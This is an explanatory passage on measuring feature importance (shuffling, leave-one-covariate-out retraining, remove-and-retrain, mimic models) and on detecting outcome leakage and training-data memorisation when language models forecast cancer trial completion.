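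The result measures what the feature adds for one learning method, given the other features. This can differ from what a single model uses, as an example in the 2016 paper shows. The simulated data had 200 cases and 500 features, only five of which affected the outcome. A lasso, a type of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, was fitted on half of the cases and kept the five real features and 12 irrelevant ones. Refitting without any one of the five clearly raised the error on the other half of the cases, while refitting without any one of the 12 hardly changed it. The original model used all 17, so a LOCO score near zero doesn't show that a model ignores a feature.

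### Retraining Models A and B

Suppose the engineer has the data and the procedure that produced Model B. Retraining without size produces the author-only predictor and raises the Brier score from 0.15055 to 0.154375. With 10,000 test cases, the standard error of this 0.003825 increase is about 0.0005.

Shuffling size raised Model B's score by 0.00765, exactly twice the increase from retraining without it. For new authors, Model B predicts 44% for large changes and 26% for small ones. The retrained model predicts 35% for both, so every prediction moves by nine points. Shuffling moves only half of the predictions, but by 18 points each. Since the Brier score depends on squared distances, the average increase, in squared percentage points, is 0.5 × 18² = 162 for shuffling and 9² = 81 for retraining. The same ratio holds for experienced authors.

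In their 2025 comparison of importance measures, Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that this factor of two is general. Retraining replaces each prediction with the average for cases that match on all other features. This raises the average squared error by V, the average variance of the original predictions among matching cases. Drawing a new value of the feature from the matching cases replaces each prediction with another from the same group, which raises the error by 2V. The proof assumes squared error and models that output the true rate for their inputs. Ordinary shuffling gives the same answer as drawing from matching cases only if the feature is unrelated to the others, as size is unrelated to the type of author.

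The cost of retraining also depends on what else is available. Suppose the company's procedure produces Model A when it has core code, whatever other features are on offer. The engineer then removes core code and retrains:

| Features left after removing core code | New Brier score | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Author | 0.1544 | 0.0106 |
| Author and size | 0.1506 | 0.0068 |
| Author, size and the "protected" label | 0.1438 | 0 |

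If the engineer removes core code and leaves author and size, the retrained model is Model B. If the label remains, the retrained model is equivalent to Model A, and removing core code does not worsen the score. Shuffling core code raises Model A's score by 0.02125 in all three rows, because Model A itself does not change. The engineer can reveal the duplication by removing core code and the label together, which Burk and colleagues call leave-one-group-out. The score then worsens by 0.0068 again.

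An engineer who doesn't know which inputs a vendor used can get an even more misleading answer. Suppose the vendor supplied Model B, and the engineer trains a replacement on every recorded column except size. Those columns include core code, so the replacement is Model A, which has a lower Brier score than Model B. The apparent importance of size is then −0.0068, although Model B uses size as an input.

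### When retraining can reveal what a model reads

Reyero Lobo and colleagues quote Molnar's objection that retraining and shuffling aren't comparable, because retraining concerns a learning method and shuffling concerns a single model. They reply that both can estimate the same property of the data, using the model only as a tool. This view is reasonable for a scientist who wants to know what predicts reverts, but the engineer wants to know what the model itself relies on.

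Their theory connects the two questions for the best possible predictor, which under standard assumptions depends on a feature exactly when that feature adds information beyond the others. If the engineer knew all of a model's inputs, that none duplicated another, and that the model was close to the best possible, retraining would show which inputs it uses. Reyero Lobo and colleagues expect well-trained models to rely mainly on informative features, and report supporting experiments with several types of model. But a vendor's model could still behave like the lasso above, which kept 12 irrelevant features, or Hooker and Mentch's random forest, which responded to a feature with no effect of its own.

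### Correlated features

Retraining and shuffling can give different results even when features aren't duplicates. In a linear model with two features, each scaled to a variance of 1 and with correlation ρ between them, shuffling a feature with coefficient β raises the mean squared error by 2β². Retraining without that feature raises the error by β²(1 − ρ²), because the retrained model can use the other feature to recover part of what the missing one contributed.

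| Correlation | Increase from shuffling | Increase from retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2β² | β² |
| 0.5 | 2β² | 0.75β² |
| 0.9 | 2β² | 0.19β² |
| 0.99 | 2β² | 0.02β² |

Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, derive formulas for any number of equally correlated features. They create the correlation by mixing independent variables, with a strength Δ that runs from 0 (no correlation) towards 1 (near-duplicates). They measure importance as the square root of the increase in error:

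- shuffling: β√(2 Var(x))
- retraining: β(1 − Δ)√(1 + c)

Here c is the fraction of the removed feature's coefficient that each remaining feature takes over. With three features and Δ = 0.5, any two have a correlation of 0.83. Squaring the formulas gives an increase of 3β² from shuffling and about 0.36β² from retraining, so the ratio is about eight instead of two.

Bladen and colleagues present their formula for c as a conjecture supported by simulations, but it gives the coefficient from regressing the removed feature on the others, so it holds exactly for a linear model with unlimited data. The formulas are less reliable for other models. In simulations with random forests, both measures followed the predicted trends, but retraining importance tended to be lower than predicted at weak correlations and higher at strong ones. These simulations were not a demanding test of the theory, because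 the simulated outcomes were linear.

Some researchers regard the low scores of correlated features as a distortion. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe a correction by Verdinelli and Wasserman that divides the retraining score by the variance in the feature that the other features can't explain. In a linear model, this recovers the feature's squared coefficient, β², whatever the correlation. The uncorrected scores are better for some purposes, though. The number of rooms in a house and its floor area overlap, for example, and the lower scores show how much each adds to a prediction that already uses the other. The correction doesn't work for an exact duplicate, because it would divide zero by zero.

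It is also hard to test whether a score is really zero. If a feature adds nothing, the two models make almost the same predictions, so the differences between their losses on individual examples shrink along with the average. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial explain in *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) that this invalidates the usual t-test. One remedy is to evaluate the two models on separate data, but this makes real effects much harder to detect.

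### Removing the highest-ranked features

Researchers also use retraining to test whether a method ranks features well. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced this test for image classifiers as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). In both the training and the test images, they blanked the pixels that a method ranked highest, and then they trained new networks from scratch. If the ranking was good, accuracy should have fallen further than when they blanked random pixels.

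The researchers retrained the networks because blanked images are unfamiliar to an existing network. When they blanked a random 90% of the pixels in each image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an existing network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on the blanked images reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still available, although the existing network couldn't use it. Several popular methods for ranking pixels by importance did no better than random choice in this test.

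Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one for which they ranked the pixels by importance. They also warn that accuracy may not fall until all of a set of redundant features have been removed, so they remove increasing shares of the pixels and look for a sudden drop in accuracy. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the test is biased towards blurry rankings.

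Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, applied the design to features with names. Their gradient-boosted trees predict whether a student will answer a question correctly, using 13 features such as the question's difficulty and the student's earlier accuracy. The data came from an online tutoring platform, with about 2.6 million answers in the 2012 set and 241,000 in the 2009 set. They ranked the features by SHAP, removed the top ones, retrained, and compared the AUC with the average from ten random removals of the same size:

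| Features removed | 2012: top-ranked | 2012: random | 2009: top-ranked | 2009: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.780 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.750 | 0.693 | 0.762 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.688 | 0.594 | 0.710 |

Removing the top-ranked features hurt performance more than removing random ones, regardless of how many were removed. The evidence is weakest for a single feature, where the gap is only about two standard deviations of the random results. Rankings by permutation importance did about as well as SHAP rankings. With seven features removed from the 2012 data, the permutation ranking lowered the AUC to 0.586, compared with 0.632 for SHAP, but with five removed SHAP did better. The study therefore supports using a sensible ranking over a random one, but gives little reason to prefer SHAP to permutation importance.

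A feature's SHAP rank was a poor guide to how much performance fell when the model was retrained without that feature alone. The time a student took over the current answer ranked third in the 2009 data and fifth in the 2012 data, but retraining without it lowered the AUC by only 0.011 and 0.006, respectively. Padi and colleagues note that a retrained model may recover some of its performance by using substitute features, and that a steady decline as more features are removed doesn't rule this out.

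A mistake in an early version of their model shows that a model can rely heavily on a feature that makes it less accurate. They had measured the difficulty of a skill by the average result on all answers except the current one. Leaving out a correct answer slightly lowers the average, so the feature revealed the answer in the training data. The model learned to use this clue, and the feature's share of total SHAP importance rose to about 36%. The test data lacked the clue, and the AUC there fell from about 0.77 to 0.63. The removal test failed until they fixed the feature. A model trained without it would probably have been more accurate, which would have made the feature's LOCO score negative.

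Retraining gave a clearer answer about why the trees had a higher AUC than a neural network that received only the skill and the correctness of each earlier answer. When Padi and colleagues retrained the trees on five features derived from the same information, the trees' AUC on the 2012 data fell from 0.777 to 0.697, close to the network's 0.700. The trees' advantage had therefore come from the extra features rather than the type of model.

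### Cost and access

Padi and colleagues needed 2,700 training runs for their removal tests. Each run took little compute, but the same design would take a very large amount for a large neural network. One run per setting is rarely enough, because many training methods involve chance. Suppose a model's Brier score has a standard deviation of 0.002 when only the random seed changes. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.0028, which could easily obscure the 0.003825 increase in Brier score from removing size. Averaging five runs of each model cuts this standard deviation to about 0.0013. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every setting for this reason.

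Someone who is training the model anyway can avoid most of the extra runs. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) describes an ensemble of many small models, each trained on a random subset of the cases and features. To remove a feature, the analyst averages the predictions of the models trained without it. This doesn't help with a model that has already been trained and isn't such an ensemble.

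Outsiders usually lack the training data as well. The engineer could train a new model on the company's own records, but its LOCO scores would reflect that model's learning method and data, not the vendor's. Outsiders can't retrain a proprietary language model because the developer keeps the weights and the training text, and few could afford to repeat the training. Even with the text, they would have no "size" column to delete. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples. A customer could remove a clue from those examples, but the model would already have learned from similar clues in its original training.

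### Fitting transparent models to the scores

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, propose a substitute for auditors who can neither retrain a model nor run it on new cases. The auditor needs a list of past cases with their features, scores and outcomes, and proceeds as follows:

1. Check that the scores rise in line with the observed risk, and rescale them if they don't.
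2. Train a transparent model to predict the black box's scores. This is the mimic model.
3. Train a second model of the same kind, on the same cases and features, to predict the outcomes. This is the outcome model.
4. Compare what each feature contributes to the two models, with confidence intervals for the differences.

The method uses models that add up a readable contribution from each feature, so the auditor can subtract one model's contributions from the other's. With enough data, a mimic of Model A would give core code a large contribution and size none, while a mimic of Model B would do the reverse. The outcome model would match Model A's mimic. The engineer could therefore use past records alone to tell Model A from Model B. But the method can't separate Model A from its twin, because their scores are identical.

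It also depends on having the right columns. If the list has no column for core code, the best mimic of Model A uses size and author, and its predictions are exactly those of Model B. The engineer would wrongly conclude that Model A uses size. One warning sign would be the mimic's poor fit to Model A's scores, with a root mean squared error of 8.2 percentage points, whereas a mimic of Model B would fit perfectly.

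Tan and colleagues use this to test for missing features. If the black box uses an unrecorded feature that helps predict the outcome, both transparent models will tend to go wrong on the same cases, so their errors should be positively correlated. In the example, the correlation would be about 0.21 for Model A. A positive correlation could also mean that the transparent models are too simple, so more flexible ones are worth trying.

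The method worked on two scores whose inputs were known. One was a simple rule for police stops that added three points for one feature and one point for each of two others. The mimic recovered those weights and gave every other feature zero weight. The other was a Chicago Police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The data had 16 features, and the police said the score used eight of them. The mimic gave importance to those eight and none to the rest, even though the unused features were useful to the outcome model.

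The results for COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, were much less conclusive. The data were Broward County records that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained through a public records request. The mimic and outcome models largely agreed on the effect of prior offences, but compared with the outcomes, the mimic overestimated the risk for Black defendants and for women, and underestimated it for white defendants and for 18- and 19-year-olds.

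These differences don't show that COMPAS uses race as an input. The test for missing features gave a correlation between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the three other scores in the study. No mimic came closer than about two points on COMPAS's ten-point scale, and a random forest did no better than a linear model. Adding 3,000 defendants to the mimic's training data barely helped, so a shortage of data is an unlikely explanation for the error. COMPAS probably uses information that the records lack. If that information is correlated with race, the mimic could assign its effect to race, just as a mimic of Model A trained without core code would assign core code's effect to size.

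## One forecasting task tested by slicing, ablation and retraining

A language model may remember a case from its training data and so, like COMPAS, may use information that an auditor's records lack. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, looked for this in forecasts of whether cancer trials would be completed. The study applied slicing, ablation and retraining to the same trials, and the slicing results alone would have supported the wrong conclusion.

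### The trials and the forecasters

Fezzi collected the records of 2,366 Phase 3 cancer trials with posted results from the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov. A gradient-boosted tree model was trained on the 1,691 trials that started by 2015. Of the other 675 trials, which formed the test set, 509 (75.4%) ran to completion and 166 stopped early. Completion doesn't mean the treatment worked, and trials often stop for reasons other than the treatment failing. Across all the records, the stated reason for stopping was lack of efficacy or futility in only 15.7% of the stopped trials, and trouble recruiting patients in 28.1%.

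Four language models also forecast the test trials: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. For each trial, each model received a description that included the disease, treatments, number of patients and eligibility rules, but not the title or registry number, and gave a probability of completion. The AUC was 0.923 for Claude, 0.874 for GPT-5.5, 0.868 for Gemini, 0.767 for DeepSeek and 0.716 for the tree.

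Fezzi's slices compare AUC, while some other studies compare calibration. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026), for example, slices the calibration of language models' forecasts by subject to find where the models forecast well. Within a slice, neither measure can distinguish two forecasters with identical predictions, even if one reads the trial's design and the other remembers its outcome.

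The AUC misses some errors that a calibration check would find. All four language models were too pessimistic, with average forecasts between 65.8% and 71.4%. DeepSeek forecast exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials, and its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from always forecasting the older trials' completion rate.

### Enrolment as design information

The number of patients in a trial looks like part of its design. The registry's guide, *Protocol Registration Data Element Definitions for Interventional and Observational Studies*, lists enrolment under "Study Design", along with the number of treatment groups. An expert could reasonably expect enrolment to matter, for example because a sponsor that plans a large trial probably has the money to finish it.

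The tree relies heavily on enrolment. Shuffling it lowers the AUC by 0.207, roughly ten times as much as shuffling the next most important feature. Retraining without it lowers the AUC by 0.160, from 0.716 to 0.556, which removes about three-quarters of the tree's advantage over random guessing. As with Models A and B, shuffling lowers the AUC more than retraining does.

Fezzi couldn't retrain the language models, so deleted the enrolment line from their prompts instead. This lowered the AUC by 0.024 for Claude, 0.030 for GPT-5.5, 0.040 for Gemini and 0.051 for DeepSeek. The losses are small, but all four intervals exclude zero.

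The enrolment field can hold either the planned or the actual number of patients, so an expert could be wrong to take these results as confirmation that the forecasters use a sensible feature of the design. For regulated trials that started on or after 18 January 2017, the US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires the actual number soon after the trial finishes collecting data on its main outcomes. If a trial planned for 600 patients stops after 150, its record will show 150. A forecaster that uses this figure is relying on a consequence of the outcome, which is known as leakage.

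The same rules require the registry to keep earlier versions of each record public. Fezzi downloaded these versions and compared each trial's planned number of patients with the actual number. The median completed trial enrolled 102% of its planned number, while the median stopped trial enrolled 47%.

| Forecast based on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Planned enrolment alone | 0.455 |
| Actual enrolment alone | 0.659 |
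| Actual enrolment divided by planned enrolment | 0.755 |
| Tree with actual enrolment | 0.716 |
| Tree with planned enrolment | 0.566 |
| Tree without enrolment | 0.556 |

The ratio of actual to planned enrolment ranks the trials better than the tree does with all its features. Planned enrolment, the only enrolment figure available when a trial starts, ranks them no better than chance (95% interval 0.405 to 0.507). The tree uses enrolment, as the expert thought, but the useful part of that field isn't information about the trial's design.

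The engineer could face the same problem if the company's records count all the comments on a code change, including complaints posted just before someone reverted it. Shuffling and retraining would show that the comment count matters, but not that some comments came too late to use in a forecast.

The small losses for the language models are harder to interpret. The models may have made little use of the leak, or they may have remembered outcomes that gave them the same information, as a duplicate feature would.

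### Slices by the date of posted results

A language model can't remember an outcome that became public after its training cut-off, the date when its training data ends. If memory improves the forecasts, we might expect them to be worse for trials whose results appeared recently. Recent trials could also be harder to forecast, so it helps to compare the models with a forecaster that can't remember individual outcomes, such as the tree. Fezzi split the test trials by the year in which their results first appeared in the registry:

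| AUC | By 2022 (295 trials) | 2023–24 (243 trials) | From 2025 (137 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, without enrolment | 0.915 | 0.887 | 0.886 |
| Tree, with enrolment | 0.789 | 0.735 | 0.550 |
| Claude, with enrolment | 0.949 | 0.908 | 0.887 |
| Tree, without enrolment | 0.570 | 0.564 | 0.517 |

In the first two rows, Claude's AUC hardly changes while the tree's falls almost to chance, so Claude doesn't seem to rely on memory. The comparison isn't fair, because only the tree has the enrolment field, but a fairer one gives a similar impression. With enrolment, Claude's AUC falls by 0.062 and the tree's by 0.239. Without it, the falls are 0.029 and 0.053.

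However, the newest slice wasn't new to the models. Every test trial had finished collecting data on its main outcomes by 16 December 2025, before Claude's cut-off in June 2026, and all but one had finished before GPT-5.5's cut-off on 1 December 2025. Sponsors typically post results about a year after a trial finishes, but news of the outcome can appear earlier.

The tree was also a poor control for difficulty, because its predictions mostly follow enrolment, which leaked less about the outcome in the newest slice. Among trials with results posted by 2022, median enrolment was 311 for completed trials and 63 for stopped ones. Among those with results posted from 2025, it was about 229 for completed trials and 358 for stopped ones, because the stopped trials in this slice had run for longer. The AUC of enrolment alone fell from 0.739 to 0.490. The tree got worse because enrolment no longer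 predicted the outcome, so its decline is little evidence of how hard the trials were to forecast from their designs.

Finally, Claude's nearly flat results are what we would expect if it had memorized trials from all three periods about equally well. They would be evidence against memorization only if at least one slice contained outcomes from after the cut-off.

Even comparing results from before and after a model's training cut-off can mislead. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model write questions based on mathematics and physics papers, and tested eight models on them. Average accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher for papers published after the models' cut-offs than for earlier ones. But when three models had to fill in words blanked out of the abstracts of 400 of these papers, they scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on those published after the cut-off.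 Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that if accuracy doesn't decline after the cut-off, that doesn't show the earlier material was absent from the training data.

### Asking the models to identify the trials

Fezzi also tested memory directly by giving each model a trial's design, without its title, registry number or enrolment, and asking whether it recognised the trial. If so, the model had to give the registry number and the outcome.

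| Model | Exact registry number, all 675 trials | Exact registry number, results posted from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 43% | 39% |

The number has eight digits, and nobody could work it out from the trial's design, so this is strong evidence that the models had seen these trials in training. The models' own claims to recognise a trial were much less informative, since every model claimed to recognise at least 89% of the trials.

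A model may recognise a trial without remembering how it ended. When the models gave a definite outcome, it matched the registry 72% to 87% of the time, but answering "completed" for every test trial would be right 75% of the time. The AUC of the recalled outcomes, 0.72 to 0.82, is better evidence of recall. Some of these outcomes may still have been guesses, since 30% of the trials that Claude recalled as stopped had actually run to completion.

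Another ablation removed nearly the whole design. Each model saw only the trial's title and registry number and was invited to use what it remembered. Its AUC was within 0.016 of its result with the full record minus enrolment (for Claude, 0.887 compared with 0.899). The design therefore added almost nothing once a model knew which trial it was. Memory may not explain all of this performance, because a title usually names the disease and the drug. With only the disease and the treatments, the models' AUCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.87, which a model could reach by knowing which kinds of drug tend to succeed.

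Claude's forecasts also had a higher AUC on the trials it could identify (0.919) than on the rest (0.849). This is another slice comparison with two explanations, since Claude may have remembered the outcomes or well-known trials may be easier to forecast. DeepSeek showed no such difference.

### Trials decided after the cut-off

To find outcomes that the models were less likely to have seen, Fezzi collected 136 other cancer trials that the registry first listed as completed or stopped on or after 1 December 2025, GPT-5.5's cut-off. Of these, 43 reached that status on or after 1 July 2026, after Claude's cut-off too. The models read each record as it stood before the status changed, without enrolment:

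| AUC without enrolment | 675 test trials | 136 trials, final from December 2025 | 43 trials, final from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.899 | 0.722 | 0.824 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.844 | 0.647 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.828 | 0.590 | 0.521 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.716 | 0.574 | 0.634 |
| Tree | 0.556 | 0.566 | 0.507 |

All four language models did much worse on the 136 trials than on the test set, and only Claude and GPT-5.5 were clearly better than chance. They may have done worse because they could no longer rely on memory or because the trials were harder. The tree's results don't show which, because without enrolment it was already close to chance and its score couldn't drop much further.

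Fezzi therefore compared models with different cut-offs. The outcomes of the 93 trials that became final between December 2025 and June 2026 could have been in Claude's training data but not in GPT-5.5's. If memory explained Claude's advantage, Claude's lead should be largest on these trials. Instead, it led by 0.010 on them and by 0.237 on the 43 later trials, whose outcomes could not have been in either model's training data. The difference between the leads is 0.227, with a 95% interval from 0.042 to 0.447.

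The estimates from two similar comparisons involving Gemini also counted against memory, but their intervals included zero. All three comparisons use the same 43 trials, so they aren't independent evidence. Only nine of the 43 stopped early, most of them for business reasons. Moving a model's forecast for one of those nine from the lowest of the 43 to the highest would lower the model's AUC by 0.11. Fezzi says the large leads on these trials are probably partly noise, and concludes only that remembered outcomes don't seem to drive the differences between models. All the models could still benefit from memory on the test set.

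The date an outcome first became public is also hard to determine. Of the 136 trials, 27 had finished collecting data on their main outcomes before 2024, although their registry status changed much later. The models ranked in the same order on a stricter set of 83 trials, which excluded any that had finished this data collection more than six months before the cut-off.

*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work it takes to establish when a trial's results first became public. Its forecasting benchmark uses language models and web searches to exclude trials with results published before a given date. Researchers checked 50 of the remaining trials by hand, spending up to four hours on each. They found earlier results for only one, in a blurry photograph of a conference poster.

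Other limits affect the whole study. The main sample includes only trials that posted results, which may differ from those that didn't. Fezzi made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and used Claude, one of the models tested, to write analysis code and draft the paper. Fezzi released all the prompts, replies and code, so others can check the figures.

### The three methods compared

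| Method | What it needed | What it found | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slicing by date of results | Forecasts, outcomes and dates | Claude's AUC nearly flat, the tree's falling | Whether Claude remembered outcomes |
| Shuffling enrolment | The trained tree and test data | Loss of 0.207 | That the field leaked the outcome |
| Withholding enrolment | Permission to send edited prompts | Losses of 0.024 to 0.051 | What the language models used instead |
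| Retraining without enrolment | The training data and procedure | Loss of 0.160 | That the field leaked the outcome |

Slicing needed the least access, but it misled because the posting date was a poor guide to what the models could have seen. Slicing instead by when each trial's status became final was part of the correction. Memory and forecasting skill should produce different results across the new slices, whereas either could produce a flat line across the original ones. The registry numbers provided evidence of memory that didn't depend on dates.

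Slicing by enrolment would probably not have exposed the leak. Overall, trials with more patients in their records were more likely to have run to completion, and the tree's forecasts closely follow the number of patients (correlation of 0.83 with its logarithm). An expert who expected large trials to do better would have seen both the outcomes and the forecasts match that expectation. A leak makes predictions fit the outcomes better, so a slice check becomes easier to pass. Fezzi found the problem by checking when the registry recorded each value, which none of the three methods does.
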